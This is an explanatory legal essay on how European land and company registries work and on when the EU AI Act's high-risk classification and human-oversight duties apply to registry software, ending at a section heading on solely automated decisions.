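# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in Public Administration and in Land and Company Registries

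## What land and company registries decide, and where a person takes part

Human oversight of an automated system means the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, disregard, correct or stop it. Public bodies use software to sort applications, read documents and sometimes make decisions. When a benefits office makes a wrong decision, it usually harms the applicant, who tends to notice. Land and company registries are a harder case because strangers rely on their records, including later buyers, lenders, and suppliers who sign contracts with someone registered as a company's director.

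A land register is an official record of plots of land, their owners and the rights that other people hold over them. According to the European e-Justice Portal, Germany's land register records the location, size and use of each plot, the owner's name and date of birth, and rights such as mortgages and easements. A company register holds companies' founding documents and the names of the people who may act for them. The registry is the public body or court department that keeps such a register. The registrar is the official, judge or court officer legally responsible for deciding on an application, and an entry is the resulting record, which has legal effects. Registers exist to provide legal certainty, which means that owners, buyers, creditors and companies can know their legal position and rely on it.

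### What an entry does

Some land registries keep a register of deeds, and others keep a register of title. A register of deeds holds the transfer documents, and anyone who wants to know who owns a plot has to work it out from the chain of documents, often with help from a notary or lawyer. A register of title names the owner. Before making the entry, the registrar has to decide whether the right can pass to that person.

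*DLS / PCC 2026 Survey* (Neocleous, 2026) collected answers from 30 European land and cadastre bodies. (A cadastre is the survey-based list of plots and their boundaries.) Twelve, including Sweden's and Ireland's, described their country's system as title registration. The Dutch and Belgian bodies answered "deeds", and the German and Spanish bodies answered "mixed". These labels may be inexact. For example, the German answer came from the surveying authorities, although the courts keep the land register, and German law gives entries much the same force as a title system does.

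When land is sold in Germany, section 873 of the German Civil Code (available in English on FAOLEX, a database of national laws) provides that ownership passes only once the parties have agreed on the transfer and the registry has entered it, so the entry creates the buyer's right. The FIM-Portal's official service description, *Grundbuch*, warns home buyers that buying a plot does not yet make them its owner. An heir, by contrast, owns the house before the register is changed, as the law-firm glossary *Land registry (Grundbuch)* notes, so the later entry only makes public a right that already exists.

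If a registrar enters the wrong brother as heir to a house, the true heir still owns it. Under the Civil Code, he can require his brother to approve a correction, with no time limit, and he can have an objection entered to warn buyers. But if the brother first sells the house to someone who does not know of the mistake, and the registry enters the sale, the buyer becomes the owner. This follows from public faith, the rule that someone who relies on the register in good faith is protected even if the entry is wrong. The rule makes buying land safe, but it also means that an owner has to discover an error before such a sale, without knowing when one might happen.

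Countries differ on who bears the loss when a register contains a mistake. In England and Wales, Schedule 8 to the Land Registration Act 2002 obliges the registrar to indemnify people who lose out through a mistake in the register, and they need not prove that anyone was careless. German law relies on the state's general liability for its officials, under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution, which requires a culpable breach of duty. This difference matters more when software makes the decision, because a claimant who must prove an official's fault presumably has a harder time if no official looked at the case.

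The register also determines which claims rank first. If a house sells for €300,000 at a forced sale and two banks hold mortgages of €250,000 each, the higher-ranked bank gets all its money back and the other gets €50,000. Under section 93 of Austria's Land Register Act (*§ 93 GBG 1955*, JUSLINE, 1955), an application is judged as of the moment it reaches the land register court. In an Austrian case on JUSLINE, the lower courts applied this rule strictly. Another court had approved a note in the register that a lawsuit was pending, but its order never reached the land register court, and a buyer's company was registered as owner. The first court refused to rank the note ahead of the buyer, and the appeal court agreed, because rank depended only on time of arrival.

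### Who decides

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Grundbuchordnung*, Germany's Land Register Code in its 2009 wording, assigns land registers to the local courts. There, a *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer with legal training who decides independently, handles most applications. Austria also uses courts. Spain's property registrars are legally trained public officials who examine documents on their own responsibility and are personally liable for the damage they cause. The Kadaster in the Netherlands, Lantmäteriet in Sweden and HM Land Registry in England and Wales are government agencies whose staff decide on the agency's behalf. The European e-Justice Portal's *Land registers* puts the European Land Registry Association's membership at 31 organisations from 27 countries, including justice ministries, registry agencies and professional bodies.

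Company registers are about as varied. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/25* (2025), all member states check company filings to some extent before entering them, but they differ in how thorough the checks are and who does them. The directive requires a preventive control in every state but lets each choose an administrative, judicial or notarial one, or a combination. In Germany, about 115 register courts do this work, on applications that notaries have sent electronically since 2007, as Adrian, Evert and colleagues report in *Herausforderungen bei der Automatisierung im Registerwesen mit symbolischer KI und maschinellem Lernen*.

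### One house sale, step by step

In a somewhat simplified example from Germany, a house buyer borrows most of the price from a bank, and the bank wants a mortgage on the house.

Before the registry receives an application, the seller and buyer declare the conveyance, their agreement that ownership should pass, in front of a notary. If they expect a long wait, the buyer can have a priority notice entered, with the seller's approval or a court injunction. The notice makes any later sale by the seller ineffective to the extent that it would defeat the buyer's claim. The notary then files two applications, one for the transfer and one for the mortgage, and may specify that the registry should not make one entry without the other.

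Much can depend on when a land registry receives an application. Under section 13 of the Land Register Code, staff should note on the application the exact time it arrived. A paper application has arrived only when it is in front of a person competent to accept it, which means the person in charge of that plot's register or staff specially appointed for the purpose. The OLG München's *Beschluss v. 23.07.2024* (2024), from Munich's higher regional court, concerns a dispute over the time of arrival. New partnership law took effect on 1 January 2024, and the applicant argued that arrival at the local court should count. The registry insisted on the time noted by its designated officer, and added that nobody could trace an earlier arrival in the night letterbox. In Liechtenstein, registry staff immediately record each application in a diary, and the diary date governs the entry, according to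 the Liechtensteinische Landesverwaltung's *Entries in the land register*.

A person or a program then matches the two applications to the correct plot and puts them in the correct place in the queue. Under section 17 of the Code (*§ 17 GBO* on LexMea), the registry must deal with the earlier application before making a later entry that affects the same right. But the Civil Code ranks rights over a plot by the sequence of the entries, or by their dates if they are in different divisions of the register. A bank can therefore lose its rank if its file is in the wrong queue, even if the time stamp was correct.

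Staff or software next extract the names, dates of birth, plot number and mortgage amount from the notary's documents and put them into the form the register will show. The plot number has to match the cadastre, since the land register identifies plots by the cadastre's numbering.

The registrar has to establish whether the parties are who they claim to be and whether they may do what they propose. In Germany the notary has usually checked identity already, so the registry looks mainly at the form of the documents and at powers of attorney. An entry requires the consent of the person whose right it affects, which is the seller for the transfer and the buyer, as the incoming owner, for the mortgage. If the seller is a company, the registrar also has to know who may sign for it, which is recorded in the company register.

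The registry now compares the application with the existing register entries. It checks whether the seller is the recorded owner and whether somebody else's priority notice, an objection, or a restriction on selling stands in the way. Much of this is data matching, although the reason for a mismatch can range from a change of surname after marriage to fraud.

Legal examination is the registrar's check that an application meets the legal conditions for an entry. For a conveyance, the registrar must find that both sides have declared their agreement, and should reject an application with a reservation attached. Some transactions also need a permit from another authority, but the registrar's role in checking this is limited. The German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) considered such a case in *Beschluss V ZB 17/23* (2024), which concerned a Berlin owner who wanted to divide a building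 into flats but lacked a permit from the district office. The registry could not ignore the missing permit, but it was not entitled to review whether the district office had been right to refuse it, and did not have to make its own inquiries.

If an application has a defect, section 18 of the Code lets the registry either refuse it with reasons or issue an interim order, which identifies the defect and sets a deadline for curing it. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, the deadline is usually one to two months and sometimes up to four. The Berlin owner applied on 29 September 2021, eight days before a second and reportedly much stricter permit rule took effect. In December the registry issued an interim order with a one-month deadline, which it extended to May 2022. In June it refused another extension. The owner objected that a refusal would mean losing the protection of having filed before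 the new rule. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that an interim order preserves an application's rank and other effects while the applicant cures the defect, but that its purpose is an orderly procedure and the registry should not store applications it cannot yet carry out.

The choice between refusing an application and issuing an interim order is a delicate legal judgment. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss V ZB 22/24* (2025), an owner in Hesse applied on 29 March 2022 to divide a property that turned out to consist of two legally separate plots. Two days later the registry pointed out the problem and set a month's deadline. The missing declaration joining the plots arrived on 13 May, one day after a new permit requirement took effect. The court held that an interim order is permissible only for a defect that the applicant can cure retroactively. A spelling mistake qualifies,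 but a declaration that nobody had made does not. The application therefore counted as received only on 13 May, and the owner needed the permit or proof that no permit was necessary. The registry's March notice did not change this, because an applicant cannot rely on an interim order issued in error. The case is probably relevant to anyone designing software that asks applicants for missing documents.

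If the house sale has no such trouble, the registry makes both entries, and at that moment the buyer becomes the owner and the bank gets its security. If a competing application arrives while the first is still waiting, the registrar must enter a priority notice or an objection to protect the first.

Notices of the entry then go to the parties or their notary, so the parties can spot a wrong name or sum before a stranger relies on it. The last step is the extract, the copy that the bank puts in its files. In Germany, only people with a legitimate interest may consult the register. A simple extract costs €10 and a certified one €20, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Land registers in EU countries*.

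### Appointing a company director

The appointment of a director goes through similar steps, from receipt to extract, but the entry has a different effect. A company's shareholders or its supervisory body normally make the appointment, and in Germany it takes effect when they make it and the director accepts; the register only publishes it. Article 14 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* (2017) obliges companies to disclose who may represent them, whether alone or jointly, and when that power ends. Suppose a company dismisses a director on 1 March, files nothing, and the ex-director signs a loan on 10 March. Under Article 16, the company cannot rely on the dismissal against the bank unless it proves that the bank knew of it. For transactions before the sixteenth day after disclosure, the company still cannot rely on the dismissal against an outsider who proves that they could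 not have known of it. Outsiders may generally rely on a fact that the company has not yet disclosed. Appointments do not compete for rank, so the minute of filing matters less than it does for a mortgage, but delay matters a great deal because the register shows the wrong person as entitled to sign until it is updated.

### Automated, assisted, rule-based, learned

A fully automated decision is one that takes legal effect without a person examining it first. The house sale would be an example if software received it, checked it and made the entry, and an official saw it only in a monthly report. An assisted decision is one that a person makes using a system's output. This very broad category includes both a registrar who reads the whole file and glances at a software summary and one who approves two hundred prepared drafts in a morning.

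How the software works is a separate matter. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, for instance that the name on the consent must match the recorded owner's. A person can trace a refusal back to the rule behind it. A learned system derives its behaviour from examples, such as thousands of past applications and their outcomes, and an explanation for a particular result can be hard to get. Either kind can assist a registrar or decide alone. (The EU's AI Act has its own definition of an AI system, which turns on whether software infers how to produce its output.)

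No German statute expressly settles whether the company register can show a usufruct on a limited partner's share, which is someone's right to draw the income from a share that another person owns. Adrian and colleagues found four published appeal decisions on the question, split two against two. In Bavarian files from 2006 to 2016 they found 18 refusals and 2 entries. Rule-based and learned systems would handle this dispute differently, but neither's output would answer the legal question. A rule-based system has nothing to apply until a person picks a side and writes it down as a rule. A learned system trained on those files would most likely propose refusal, because registrars mostly refused.

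### Where a person can come in

A person can most obviously take part by making the decision itself. In the house sale, that means carrying out the legal examination, choosing between refusal and an interim order, and making the entry. A person may also decide smaller questions along the way, such as which of two similar plot numbers the notary meant.

A registry may instead let software handle a step and have people review a sample afterwards. This suits extracted data, because a reviewer can compare a hundred records with their source documents and estimate the software's error rate. Sampling protects register entries less well. It can reveal a recurring fault, but a single wrong entry outside the sample stays in the register, and a good-faith buyer may rely on it before the next review.

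The practice of referring exceptions to someone else for a decision is older than software. Section 12c of the Land Register Code lets a court clerk correct names and keep the register in line with the cadastre, but not make changes that would amount to a legal correction or would correct a mistake about ownership. Under Bavaria's more detailed instructions for its land registries, the *BayGBGA*, even undoing an accidental *Rötung*, the red marking that shows an entry as deleted, has to be referred upward for a decision. A program could similarly pass regular cases and set unusual ones aside for a registrar. This works only if the program can detect the unusual cases, and a well-forged power of attorney looks like a genuine one.

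People also decide complaints. An applicant who disagrees with the clerk about an extract can take it to the land register judge, and only the judge's decision can be appealed. Interim orders can also be appealed, and the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed in the Berlin case that the same is true of a refusal to extend the deadline. But complaints mostly come from applicants who did not get what they wanted. When a registry wrongly makes an entry, the applicant is content, and the person who has lost a right may not find out for years.

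## When the EU AI Act's oversight rules apply to a registry

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. If a registry's software falls outside that class, the Act does not require that anyone be able to override or stop it, though other laws may. Classification depends on the software's purpose, and the Act has no high-risk category for software that decides who owns a house.

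A registry's software is high-risk under the Act if it is an AI system, its purpose appears in Annex III (the Act's list of high-risk uses), and Article 6(3) does not exempt it. Products such as medical devices can become high-risk by a separate route, which hardly concerns registries.

The provider must classify the system. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. A justice ministry that builds software for its own register courts would be a provider. A registry that only buys software can also become one under Article 25, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk task.

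The most detailed guidance so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The draft's chapter on courts contains no example from a land or company register, so its consequences for registries must mostly be inferred.

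### Is the software an AI system?

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after release but need not. The European Commission points out that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules defined solely by people.

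A program that compares the seller's name with the recorded owner's and rejects any mismatch is not an AI system, so the AI Act would not apply even if the program could refuse applications or make entries with no person involved. The Act's definition of an AI system does cover a language model that suggests commas for a registrar's letter.

Rule-based software can still count as AI under the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that inference means producing output without being bound solely by human-defined rules. The Commission looks mainly at how developers built the system, and it accepts logic- and knowledge-based methods, alongside machine learning, as techniques that enable inference. Its final text on the subject is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).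 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also treats some rule-based software as AI. The list of AI types it added for the bodies that certify systems includes expert systems and other symbolic AI, meaning software that reasons with facts and rules written by people.

Suppose a developer encodes a few hundred rules of land law, and a reasoning engine combines them to conclude that an application needs a permit. The engine derived that conclusion itself, although people wrote every rule. Such a system could well count as AI, while a fixed checklist of the same rules probably would not. Lawyers have not found this line easy to draw. Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), saw no obvious underlying logic in the examples the Commission chose for the first version of its guidelines.

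Any system trained on past filings clearly meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system, as does any language model. The definition also covers the German research prototype for company filings, which combines symbolic AI with machine learning.

### Uses on the high-risk list

Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The list is exhaustive and does not include keeping property or company records, so a registry's system can be high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the listed uses. That purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If these present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended too.

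Point 5(a) concerns public authorities that assess whether people qualify for essential public assistance benefits and services. Recital 58 mentions healthcare, social security and housing assistance. Registering a mortgage is a public service, and arguably an essential one, but it isn't assistance, so point 5(a) probably does not cover it. Point 5(a) could cover a welfare office that uses AI to search the land register for undeclared houses when deciding a claim. The office's system would then be high-risk, including any module that the registry had built into it. Point 5(a) is also limited to natural persons, meaning human beings, so it excludes systems that assess only companies but not systems that assess both companies and people.

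Point 6 covers certain uses of AI by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, including profiling people in a criminal investigation. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to. The system is not high-risk under point 6 because the firm acts on its own behalf. A registry that screens new companies for money laundering under its own legal duty is probably in the same position, although it is a public body and the firm is not. The registry's system would fall under point 6 if the police asked the registry to run it on the directors of a particular company, because supporting an authority in specific cases at its request counts as acting on its behalf. Recital 59 excludes financial intelligence units, the agencies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions, from point 6 when they do administrative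 work under anti-money-laundering law.

Point 2 covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure. The Commission's list of such infrastructure consists of services such as internet exchange points, cloud computing and data centres, and does not include land registers. The "name registries" on the list are the bodies that run internet domain endings such as .de. A system counts only if a member state has designated its operator as a critical entity and the system protects against physical harm. The Commission expressly excludes harm to rights. Software that stops hackers from altering ownership records is therefore not a safety component, though an AI-controlled fire alarm in the data centre that stores those records may be one.

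Two other entries on the list are easy to overlook. A company register that accepts online applications may compare a founder's live face with the passport photo. This is not a high-risk use because it only verifies a claimed identity, but the Commission considers checking the same face against a criminal database high-risk. Point 4(b) covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so a tool that rates clerks by the number of applications they process would be high-risk even in a registry that uses no AI for its decisions.

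### Registers kept by courts

Point 8(a), on justice, matters most in countries such as Germany and Austria, where courts keep the registers. It covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The point is not limited to natural persons, so a register court is not exempt just because its applicants are companies.

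A registry run by a government agency, such as the Dutch Kadaster, is almost certainly outside point 8(a). The European Commission excludes even bodies that decide cases much as courts do, such as competition authorities, if they act as administrative bodies. Software that a notary uses to prepare an application should also be outside point 8(a), because the Commission does not regard notaries as judicial authorities and does not consider the parties' own representatives to be acting for the court.

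It is much less clear whether a register court is a judicial authority when it makes an entry. The Act does not define the term, and the Commission's draft contains support for both answers.

The argument for excluding registration starts from the function the court is performing at the time. In the Commission's view, a body counts as a judicial authority only while it performs judicial functions, and it is not doing so when it exercises administrative authority without having to adjudicate a specific case. The Court of Justice has long used almost the same test to decide which national courts may refer questions about EU law to it, and it has applied that test to registers several times.

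In *Salzmann* (C-178/99, 2001), an Austrian district court handling an application to enter a land sale in the land register asked the Court of Justice for a ruling. The Court declined because a court that decides on such an entry is not resolving a dispute. It declined again in *Lutz* (C-182/00), where the request came from an Austrian court that kept the company register. In *Cartesio* (C-210/06, 2008), a Hungarian company appealed after the register court refused to record that it had moved its seat to Italy. The Court of Justice accepted the appeal court's questions, although nobody opposed the company in the proceedings, because an appeal court that reviews a refusal is deciding a legal dispute.

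If point 8(a) is read in line with these rulings, a *Rechtspfleger* who enters a mortgage is doing administrative work and AI that helps with it is not high-risk, while AI that helps an appeal court review a refusal is high-risk. This reading would also treat countries more alike. Otherwise the same drafting tool would be high-risk in Munich but not in the Netherlands, although the Commission expects classification to have a uniform effect in all member states.

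Legal examination, on the other hand, looks very much like what point 8(a) describes. In the Berlin case, the registry had to decide whether a missing permit prevented an entry, and in the Hesse case, whether a late declaration could count retroactively. Both registries were applying law to facts, and their answers affected what the owners could do with their buildings. The European Commission wants "applying the law" read broadly, to cover parts of a legal assessment as well as the whole.

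The Commission's treatment of payment orders also makes it harder to argue for excluding registration. An order for payment requires a debtor to pay, and is usually made on the creditor's application without a hearing. The Commission's draft lists a system that draws up these orders for undisputed debts as high-risk, and allows it no exemption because its work is so close to the decision. It is not obvious why a system that registers undisputed mortgages should be treated differently. In Germany the same kind of court officer, the *Rechtspfleger*, generally handles both payment orders and mortgage registrations.

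A payment order, though, gives one person an enforceable claim against another, who may simply have failed to reply, whereas a registrar normally acts on the consent of the person whose right is at stake. If two brothers both claim to have inherited a house, the registrar cannot decide who is right, and they have to go to a civil court.

One can also object that *Salzmann* and *Lutz* concern who may ask the Court of Justice for a ruling, while point 8(a) is meant to protect fair trials from biased, mistaken or opaque tools. And the Court has not always required an actual dispute. In *WB* (C-658/17), on EU inheritance law, it held that an authority exercises judicial functions if it has the power to hear and determine inheritance disputes, even where the procedure at hand is uncontested. The Commission cites *WB*, but none of the three register cases, in its discussion of judicial authorities.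 It also accepts that the term can cover authorities that "constitute part of the judicial system", and a land register office inside a local court easily fits that description.

The register cases concern registration itself, so they probably carry more weight than an analogy with payment orders. Ordinary registration therefore seems to fall outside point 8(a), but a provider who relies on this conclusion is relying on a non-binding draft and on rulings on a different legal question.

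A registration tool is still high-risk if a justice ministry orders it for both registrars and the judges who hear appeals against them, because its intended purpose then includes the appeals. A ministry that wants to avoid this has to limit the tool to registration, consistently, in every document that describes it.

Even if a register court turns out to be a judicial authority, much of its software will be unaffected. The Commission excludes purely ancillary work, and its examples are routine tasks in any registry. They include checking that someone has paid the court fee, processing electronic signatures, finding delivery addresses, sending out documents, and verifying powers of attorney.

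Powers of attorney are a surprising item on that list. In a lawsuit, a power of attorney usually just shows that a lawyer may act for a client, but in a house sale it may be the only evidence that the owner agreed to sell, and somebody has to judge whether it covers the house and is still in force. The Commission limits ancillary work to activities that do not affect the adjudication of individual cases. A system that checks that a power of attorney is in the file would meet this condition more easily than one that interprets it.

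A system that finds judgments by keyword or general area of law is only a search engine, but one that reads the application and picks out the precedents that fit it is assisting with legal interpretation. The second kind is high-risk if the court is acting judicially.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does one of four kinds of limited work. This exemption matters mainly to register courts, because agencies' systems are seldom on the list. The European Commission wants the four grounds read narrowly. The system has to fit one of them and must not materially influence the outcome of the decision, so a provider cannot rely only on the argument that its system is harmless.

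One ground for exemption is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. In a registry, it might sort incoming files into transfers, mortgages and corrections, or detect that a notary has sent the same application twice. The Commission would also allow a system that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them. But as the Hesse case showed, whether an owner can supply a missing declaration later may be a legal question, and software that decides it is doing more than clerical work. The Commission denies the exemption to systems that recommend whether a court should admit a case, unless they make only technical checks. It also considers that a system goes beyond a narrow procedural task if it ranks documents or labels them as more or less useful.

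A system may also improve work that a person has already finished. It could correct the grammar in a registrar's refusal, or flag that the plot number in a completed draft differs from the one in the deed. But an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position, which leaves little room for automatic corrections to a register entry. If a registrar has typed €25,000 for a mortgage of €250,000, software may point out the missing zero, but inserting it automatically would change what the bank can claim.

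The exemption also covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from those patterns. A registry could use one to list which of a year's completed decisions on the disputed question of usufructs in partnership shares went against the usual practice. A person would have to review each listed decision properly, with all the original evidence, before anyone changed it. The system may not use past decisions to propose an outcome for a new application.

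Finally, a system may do preparatory work, such as gathering the existing entries for a plot, the matching cadastre data and the relevant statutes before a registrar opens the file. Drafting an interim order would not count as preparatory, because the Commission excludes any system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

None of these grounds exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. Estimating from past filings how likely a director is to be a front for someone else is profiling, and rating the registrars in the previous example would be too. Reading a director's name and date of birth off a form is not. Profiling does not add a system to the list in Annex III, however, so scoring directors for fraud risk does not make an agency's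 system high-risk if that use is not listed there.

A provider cannot avoid the rules by dividing one system into harmless-looking parts. Where several components together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as a single system. It gives the example of a tool for repetitive court cases that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the new one. The extraction part could be exempt if it stood alone, but the tool as a whole is high-risk. In a register court acting judicially, a module that extracts names and sums from deeds might be exempt if it only helped a clerk with correspondence. It would lose the exemption if its output fed a program that drafts refusals. The same applies to agentic systems, where several AI components work in sequence and pass work to one another.

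The European Commission reasons that having a registrar approve every result does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, because a person's involvement cannot change what the system is for. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider cannot use that oversight to avoid high-risk status. A person's role can still serve as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

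If point 8(a) covers registration, a court whose registrar reads and signs every AI draft has a high-risk system. An agency that lets AI make entries without human review may not have one, even though this arrangement is presumably more worrying for an owner whose name has disappeared from the register.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before putting the system into use, they must write down which ground applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the written assessment, reject it, and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

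### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards providers need and the national authorities were both behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published and that the others were still in development.

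Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that entered service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

Suppose a German state introduces an AI tool for its appeal courts in land register cases in March 2027. If the design stays the same, the state has until August 2030 to comply. It can still install the tool in more courts in 2029, because the rule depends on when the first unit of that model entered service. But if the developer substantially redesigns the tool in January 2028, the provider must meet the full requirements immediately. This gives courts a reason to introduce systems before the deadline and then leave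 their design unchanged, which may not be ideal if early use reveals faults that call for a redesign.

### What applies to other systems

A registry whose AI system is not high-risk still has a few duties under the Act. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, which is roughly the ability to use AI systems with an understanding of what they can and cannot do. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

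The Act's bans apply to everybody. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Registries are unlikely to risk breaching most of them, but one that used webcams to monitor clerks' moods would risk breaching the ban on workplace emotion recognition.

Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that these duties should help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. For example, if a registry's website has a chatbot that tells home buyers which documents to send, the chatbot's provider must make sure buyers know it is not a person, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. They had until 2 December 2026 to start doing this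 for systems that were on the market before August.

The Act also lets providers and deployers of ordinary AI systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. A registry might do this if it suspected that a learned system was flagging applications with foreign names too often. This provision does not require the registry to check for such bias.

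None of these duties requires a person to check the software's decision before it is entered in the register. Data protection law, which the AI Act leaves unaffected, may require this. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing, whether the software infers its answer or follows a fixed checklist. National laws on who may decide an application also continue to apply.

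## What EU law requires of the person who oversees

A registry may have to comply with both the AI Act's oversight rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If it uses a simple checklist program for land sales between companies, it may fall largely outside both, because the program is not an AI system and the GDPR protects only people.

Suppose a register court uses a high-risk AI system when the AI Act's oversight duties begin in December 2027. The system reads each application, compares it with the register, and drafts an entry, an interim order or a refusal. A registrar then approves or changes the draft.

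### What the provider must build in

Most of Article 14 is about design. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says a provider must develop a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a busy registrar will read the software's summary of a deed instead of the deed, so it should not assume that somebody always opens the original.

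The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might design a screen that shows the deed next to the draft entry, and tell the registry to have a second person check every refusal that depends on a power of attorney.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. If the software often misreads handwritten deeds, for example, a registrar should know this before reviewing any files. Someone also has to watch the totals, because a registrar who sees thirty files a day may not notice if an update raises the share of recommended refusals from 5% to 10%.

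Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A provider might warn them of it in the manual or on the screen.

The person who oversees has to be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "92%" next to a draft refusal, the registrar needs to know what the number measures. It could mean that 92 out of 100 such drafts turned out to be right, or only that the application resembles ones that registrars refused in the past.

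In any particular case, an overseer must be able to choose not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A registrar would need a way to close the draft and write a different decision. In a land register, public faith can make it too late to reverse an entry, so the registrar has to be able to override the output before the entry takes effect.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or stop it, and it should then halt in a safe state. For a registry, this presumably means that the software stops making entries but the registry still records when applications arrive. If the stop button also shut down the intake of applications, a bank could lose its rank.

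Article 14 also requires two people to confirm results separately, but only for remote biometric identification, which a registry is unlikely to use.

Article 14 does not require a person to examine each application before the decision takes effect. A provider could argue that a registrar who monitors an automatic system and can stop it is exercising effective oversight. That argument would be hard to defend for ownership entries but is more plausible for a step the registry can easily undo, such as sorting files.

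### What the registry must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A registry must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It may otherwise organise the work as it likes.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A registrar who approves two hundred drafts in four hours has 72 seconds for each. This may be enough to compare a plot number with the deed, but not to read a long power of attorney and decide whether it covers the sale. A registry that required this pace would struggle to show that it supports its overseers or that their oversight is effective.

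A German *Rechtspfleger* decides independently and so clearly has the authority to depart from a draft. A clerk in a government agency may need a team leader's permission to do so, in which case the agency would have to remove that requirement or make the team leader the overseer. Software can also discourage departures. If approving a draft takes one click and departing from it requires a written justification, a clerk with a full queue has a reason to approve.

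The registry must keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as it controls them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. For a land register, the appropriate period would probably have to be much longer, subject to data protection law, because an heir may discover a wrong entry years later.

A log that records only "approved, 10:42" is not very useful in such a dispute. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, distinguishes documenting that a review occurred from being able to show later what the review involved. Its example is a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. For a registrar, the equivalent record might contain the draft as it appeared on screen, the software version, the documents the registrar opened, and any changes.

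Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A court that noticed its software confusing plots with the same number in neighbouring districts would probably have to suspend the software and report the problem. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell the affected staff and their representatives that it will be used. If the system makes or assists decisions about natural persons, the deployer must tell them that it is being used, so the court would have to inform a house buyer but not a company.

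Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The current text of Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those people risk. They must also describe the oversight measures and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. A careful assessment for a land registry would include people who do not file applications, such as heirs and owners who live abroad. The registry must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not expressly require it to test whether its registrars catch errors.

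Many registries will already have to write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Since the 2026 amendment, they can refer to that document or copy parts of it when they write the fundamental rights assessment. However, a data protection assessment may not cover every harm that a wrong entry can cause.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

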